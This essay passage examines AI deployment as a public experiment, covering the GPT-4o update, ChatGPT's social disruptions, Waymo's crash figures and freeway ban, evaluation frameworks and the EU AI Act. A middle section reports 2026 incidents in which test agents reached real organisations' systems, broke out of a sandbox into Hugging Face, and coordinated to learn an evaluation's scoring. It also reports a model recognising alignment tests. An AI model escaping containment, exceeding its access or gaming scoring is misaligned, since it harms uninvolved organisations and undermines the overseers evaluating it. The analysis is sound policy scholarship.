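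The main complaint about learning by releasing is that the company learns while the public takes the risk. Mollen points out that private firms increasingly decide which questions AI researchers ask, and may prefer questions whose answers make money. They can also keep the data, so nobody else can check the findings. OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-4o, but it published only its conclusions, without the ratings or test results behind them. The Decoder has also remarked that learning from real use fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to want someone other than the company to judge when a product is ready, though it doesn't make the argument for learning by releasing wrong.

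Users contribute to the learning in a narrow way. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, found that their design limits how people can take part in developing the system. Users can give a thumbs-down to tell OpenAI that an answer was bad, but not to object to having a chatbot trained on people's approval.

Consent is another problem. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People can't agree to a test they don't know about, and Mollen adds that even those who do know may be unable to really opt out if their employer or a government office uses the system. In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen argues that researchers often could not honour informed consent and the right to withdraw without severely altering real-world research. Mollen concludes that such research needs its own ethics, which can't simply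 copy the existing rules.

For a chatbot, though, part of the problem looks solvable. OpenAI can ask users on screen before it tries a new version on them, and after the GPT-4o affair it said that it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase. Volunteers may be keener on the product than other users, which would make their reactions a less reliable guide to everyone else's, but asking first seems worth that drawback. Asking users would still do nothing for people who are affected by a chatbot without using it.

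### Disruptions outside the chat window

Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, was one of these people. In late 2022 voters told him that ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal who had served time for his part in a foreign bribery scandal. In fact he was the whistleblower who had exposed it. His lawyers took the first steps toward a defamation case in March 2023. OpenAI rejected the claim, and Hood eventually dropped it. ChatGPT began answering any question about him with an error message, but it could still produce false statements about him when someone asked about the scandal.

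Wang, Cooper and Eby (2023), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, use Hood's case and two others to argue that developers look for effects in the wrong place. OpenAI evaluated its models for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in conversations with individual users. Wang and colleagues instead used press coverage from March to May 2023 to study "disruptive events", in which a new system stops an institution from handling a problem in its usual way. They asked who had the means to cope.

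Education is the clearest example Wang and colleagues give. Teachers had relied on the company Turnitin to compare students' essays with existing texts, which does not work well when a chatbot writes a new essay each time. OpenAI released ChatGPT without a tool for detecting its output, and the one it offered two months later recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Other researchers found that detectors often misclassified the work of students who were not native English speakers. ChatGPT had tested whether essays could still be used to assess students, and this led to tests of the students' honesty and then of the detectors. Marres and Stark would call this an ecology of testing, although Wang and colleagues are more interested in the unequal burdens.

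At work, the problem was confidential data. Samsung let its staff use ChatGPT, then discovered that three engineers had entered sensitive information, including source code. It banned the chatbot and could afford to consider building its own, an option a small firm would not have.

Wang and colleagues chose events that were already in the news and deliberately concentrated on harm, so their study can't show how common such disruptions were or whether they outweighed the benefits. It does show that little of this disruption would have reached OpenAI through its rating buttons. In Marres and Stark's terms, the chat window was a test environment, but the classrooms and offices that ChatGPT changed mostly were not, because no one had set up a way to report those changes back.

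Wang and colleagues want developers to start with the groups that a system is likely to affect most, as in drug trials, and to send researchers to see how people use it. OpenAI's own researchers had recommended staggered releases in 2019. Wang and colleagues also think that focus groups with teachers could have warned OpenAI about essays before the launch. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that society can discover such problems only by living through them. Wang and colleagues concede that researchers would still choose whom to consult and on what terms.

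In *A call for democratic experimentation with AI*, Jensen and Ratner (2024) start from the people Wang and colleagues show coping with disruption. They examine four cases in which people outside the technology companies shaped AI by experimenting with how to build, organise and use it. They call this "experimentation in the wild" and regard it as a form of democracy in Dewey's sense, a continuing process in which people inquire and argue together. Such experimentation brings in more points of view than a company does when it recruits people to test its products.

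Some people have rejected the role of tester. In November 2024 a message appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, with a link that gave the public access to Sora, an OpenAI model still in testing. McKelvey and colleagues (2024) ask whether this was a "revolt of the beta testers".

Whether experiments outside a company's control are democratic depends on who gets a say in them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, required his students to write with ChatGPT within weeks of its launch. The students did not choose this experiment, even though OpenAI had not planned it. Jensen and Ratner recognise the problem, since their ideals for legitimate experiments include giving the people affected a real part in them. Outsiders are also limited in what they can change, since a teacher can redesign an assignment around ChatGPT but only OpenAI could withdraw the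 April update.

### When tests reached real systems

All these arguments assume that a company tests a model in private before exposing the public to it. In 2026 that assumption failed several times. The AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic reported a fourth case on 9 September. According to Anthropic, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The company judged that the models had carried on recklessly despite signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

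OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Anthropic's testers were wrong about where their test ended, whereas OpenAI's agents got past a boundary the company had set.

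The researchers were studying the models, so neither company was experimenting on the public in the strict sense. Nor were the companies testing the settings, in Marres and Stark's sense, because nobody had equipped the organisations to supply data. The nearest parallel in their essay is the fallout from the Trinity test, which reached people the testers had not thought of as involved. Marres and Stark have not made this comparison themselves, and it is imperfect because the agents, unlike drifting fallout, acted on the systems they reached.

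The incidents weaken the idea that the public is safe from a model until its release. Anthropic ran its tests without the cybersecurity safeguards built into its released models, as is normal when testers want to know what a model can do. The affected organisations were therefore exposed to a less restricted Claude than a paying customer would have been. They had not agreed to take part, and an opt-in phase would not have helped them.

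Lawsuits and official inquiries followed the 2026 incidents, but the companies held much of the evidence in their own records, as Facebook had with its personality tests. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. By September it had also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

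## How AI deployments could be evaluated and who answers for them

Most evaluations of AI end in a score or a pass. Once people are using a system, they also need to know what it changes and for whom, who can find out, and who can stop it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe AI in use as an ongoing exchange between people and models rather than a set of pass/fail tests, and note that it also affects people who never use the system. Driverless taxis show the difference well because Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has an unusually good score.

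### What Waymo's crash rate leaves out

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, across more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company also reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If 841 is 82% of the human total, comparable drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, or 3.8 per million miles, and Waymo had about 185, or 0.7 per million miles.

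An outside study reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

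These figures show that Waymo's cars have very probably hurt fewer people on the roads where they have operated than human drivers would have over the same distance. That is a large benefit, and critics of driverless cars should accept it. The figures are less useful for predicting what will happen in a new city or with new software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

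On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not count in its crash rate. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

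The crash rate and the ban are consistent. The rate is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and the particular danger to people repairing a freeway may hardly affect it. Three cars entered a closure without hitting anyone, which is little reassurance to the people working there. The rate also leaves out the police officer's extra work, the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck, and any cyclist who now takes another route.

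The service had provoked other tests before the ban. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, so the closure on Route 101 in effect tested the repair, and the repair failed. A video of the encounter with the Highway Patrol spread before the DMV's order became public. The department now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By 30 November Waymo had issued two more recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

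This sequence fits Marres and Stark's idea of an ecology of testing, although it is not their example. Another 270 million miles would make the crash rate more precise, but the DMV still would not know whether a car can recognise a closed lane. The road workers had no power to stop the cars. The DMV could stop them in California, but the pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was Waymo's own decision.

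### Evaluating AI in use

Evaluators can count a self-driving car's crashes, but it is harder to say what they should count when a school adopts a chatbot. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from second-order effects, such as how people's work changes once they rely on the answers. Developers mostly use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that measure first-order effects. Schwartz and colleagues propose adding red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, and field testing, which shows how often it fails in regular use.

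In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) have since set out the steps as a six-stage cycle, using the example of a classroom chatbot. School leaders, teachers and the community first say what matters to them, such as the risk that teachers and students might let the chatbot make their decisions. Evaluators call this "over-reliance" and decide what behaviour would reveal it, such as teachers checking the chatbot's material less carefully. They then have people use the chatbot, analyse what happened, explain the findings to the school and keep monitoring. Teachers' habits could change without any change in the chatbot's benchmark score.

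The first stage, context specification, determines what the rest of the evaluation can detect. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, imagine a publicly owned rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. The ranking can influence staff through the order in which they see applications, and testing the model alone would not show this effect. The operator therefore asks whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff are losing skills, whether liability is shifting to frontline workers, and who benefits while others take on new risks.

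These are much better questions than whether the tool passes, but it matters a lot who gets to ask them. Holmes and colleagues include potentially affected people among those who should have a say, yet the interviews they describe for setting the evaluation's purpose are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. An applicant, if interviewed, might have asked how to challenge a low ranking.

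Schwartz and Waters want to do this work on a larger scale through a forum called FRAME, based at Virginia State University. Large panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapted or abandoned the systems. For dangerous subjects, participants would do safer proxy tasks. Stark's point about proxies applies here too, because somebody would still have to show that the panel's behaviour resembles what happens in a school or a hospital. So far, all four proposals are largely plans with hypothetical examples. Schwartz is an author of each one, so their agreement is not independent support.

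In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK AI Security Institute, explain another problem with tests of the most advanced models. If a model recognises a test and acts on that knowledge, its behaviour may no longer indicate what it would do in real use. In December 2026 the institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had, in 96% of cases, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

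Marres has been working on a different problem, how people decide what the trouble with AI is. In *The Shape-Shifter* (2026), Gobbo, Marres and colleagues described a workshop they held in London in March 2023 with 35 people from universities, government, industry, campaign groups and the arts. Working in groups, participants took a public controversy about AI, such as the one over Kosinski's claim to detect sexual orientation from photographs, and built its "shape" out of cardboard strips and plasticine. They judged it by five indicators: relevance, participation, situatedness, power and solvability. They could then reshape it to show what a better debate would look like.

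The workshop evaluated arguments about AI rather than AI systems, and its participants were experts, so it can't replace a field test or a vote. It could help evaluators choose what to measure before a field test. Of the methods described here, this one is closest to Marres and Stark because it builds on Marres's earlier work on how people take part in public issues through objects and settings. Schwartz and her co-authors start from measurement science and seem to have independently reached a similar conclusion, that evaluators should study people's responses to a system rather than remove them as noise.

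For now, outsiders do much of the detailed evaluation of AI's social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders. They also interviewed ten people who work for developers. They scored each report from 0 to 3 for its detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered data and moderation work.

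That comparison probably favours the outside evaluators, because a developer scored zero for leaving a subject out, whereas Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the evaluation. A more reliable finding is that outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much energy a model used or who labelled its data. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said the environment had become a sensitive subject, so companies "just don't report anything".

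Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used, such as inequality or lost trust. A school therefore could not learn how a chatbot affects its teachers, even from complete marks on all seven subjects.

### Conditions for a responsible experiment

Better measurement doesn't settle who may expose the public to a system. Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) proposes 16 conditions for introducing such a technology, based on the principles of medical research ethics. Many are about learning without doing much damage. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and those in charge should contain the risks, monitor the effects, scale up deliberately and be willing to stop. They should also have reason to expect some social benefit.

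Other conditions concern the people exposed. Somebody must be clearly responsible for each part of the experiment, including stopping it. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, and the people exposed should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and the hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly. People who suffer irreversible harm should be compensated.

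The GPT-4o update would do badly on this list. OpenAI monitored it and soon withdrew it, but had not told users about the change or tested it for sycophancy first. Waymo does better because a public authority can restrict its operating permit, though pedestrians can't withdraw from the streets where it drives.

In *Testing future societies?* (2019), Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer came close to Marres and Stark's argument a year before them, also drawing on MacKenzie and Pinch. They studied a smart energy campus in Berlin and a renewable energy network in rural Anhalt. Both were test beds, places where people try out new technology together with new rules and ways of living. They concluded that test beds test and rearrange society as well as the technology. The Berlin campus was fenced off, so its residents were testing a future for Berlin largely without the city's people.

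Engels and colleagues found that such projects usually have no plan for failure. A flagship scheme may be too politically important to be allowed to fail, which makes it a poor test. They therefore call for projects to be planned so that they can be reversed, with checkpoints and possible exits, and for clear criteria by which the public can judge the result. Reversing a project is different from reversing the harm it causes, which is the subject of van de Poel's condition. A city can take driverless cars off a road overnight, but that doesn't heal anyone they have injured or bring back a bus service that closed because of them. Checkpoints therefore have to come before people and institutions depend on the new arrangement.

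### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions binding. Article 60 covers companies that want to test certain high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, in real conditions before putting them on the market. The company must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, and can normally go ahead if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and may be extended by another six. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

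Article 60 lets the police test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards. If the law had applied in Britain, London's trials could not have met the condition on harm, because officers stopped strangers after false alerts. Article 60 covers much of what legal scholars asked for after the police trials, though it deals less with whether a test can give a reliable answer.

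Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main duties for these high-risk systems until December 2027. Until then, a company that openly tests a system seems to face stricter conditions than one that starts selling it. Article 60 doesn't cover driverless cars, which come under vehicle law, or the general release of a chatbot. Companies must register their tests in an EU database, but only the authorities can see the entries unless the company agrees to make them public.

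The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so it's unclear whether it applies to the 2026 incidents, when AI agents reached other organisations' systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests outside the Act, The Next Web reported in October. The Act's definition gives them some support, because it limits real-world testing to tests that a company runs outside a simulated environment to gather data, and Anthropic's testers thought they were running a simulation. But a company shouldn't gain legal protection because its simulation failed to contain the agents. The exemption also wouldn't obviously cover a model already on sale, and other laws, including those against hacking, still apply.

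Regulators may soon test that argument. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The allegation is unproven, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep private.

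Most outsiders have no such power. METR could examine Anthropic's transcripts because Anthropic agreed to it. Anyone in the EU can complain to a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, but complaining doesn't give them a right to see the evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This restores some of the access that researchers lost when Facebook tightened its rules, but AI developers as such have no equivalent duty.

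Reuel and colleagues recommend rights of access for researchers, steady funding for outside evaluators and "safe harbours" to protect developers who report problems in good faith. Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a safe harbour in 2024 for the evaluators themselves, who can lose their accounts or face legal threats if they probe a model in ways the company forbids. Protecting evaluators seems more urgent than protecting developers, because a company can easily prevent a counter-test that needs its permission.

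### Consent and delay

Companies can't get consent from everyone a deployment affects, but that doesn't remove the need for permission. A car company can't ask every pedestrian, and if one refusal were enough to stop a service, no city could build a road either. Individuals also couldn't refuse the risk of nuclear fallout, which was addressed collectively through the test ban. Van de Poel's conditions similarly include approval by a legitimate public body and a continuing say for the people affected, as well as individual withdrawal where possible. Engels and colleagues are warier, since elected representatives often approve test beds as ordinary infrastructure even when the projects have scientific aims. The approval should at least treat the deployment as an experiment, with a stated purpose and a way to end it.

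The objection from delay is stronger. Waymo estimates that human drivers cause about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If that is right, every million miles that regulators keep from Waymo could mean three more such crashes, provided that the passengers would otherwise have travelled by car with comparable drivers. Reimer thinks driverless cars must be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand. Taken literally, that means at least ten times safer, and an 82% reduction is less than six times. Holding the service back until it met that standard would leave people to be hurt in crashes it could already have prevented.

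But this argument only works where there is good evidence that a system helps, and there rarely is for a new chatbot in a school. It also supports narrow restrictions over a general ban or permission. California stopped Waymo's driverless rides on freeways, where the cars kept entering work zones, but let the company continue them on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Even this restriction may lead to some injuries that Waymo would have prevented. We can't tell how many from Waymo's overall crash rate, because it doesn't separate freeways from other roads.
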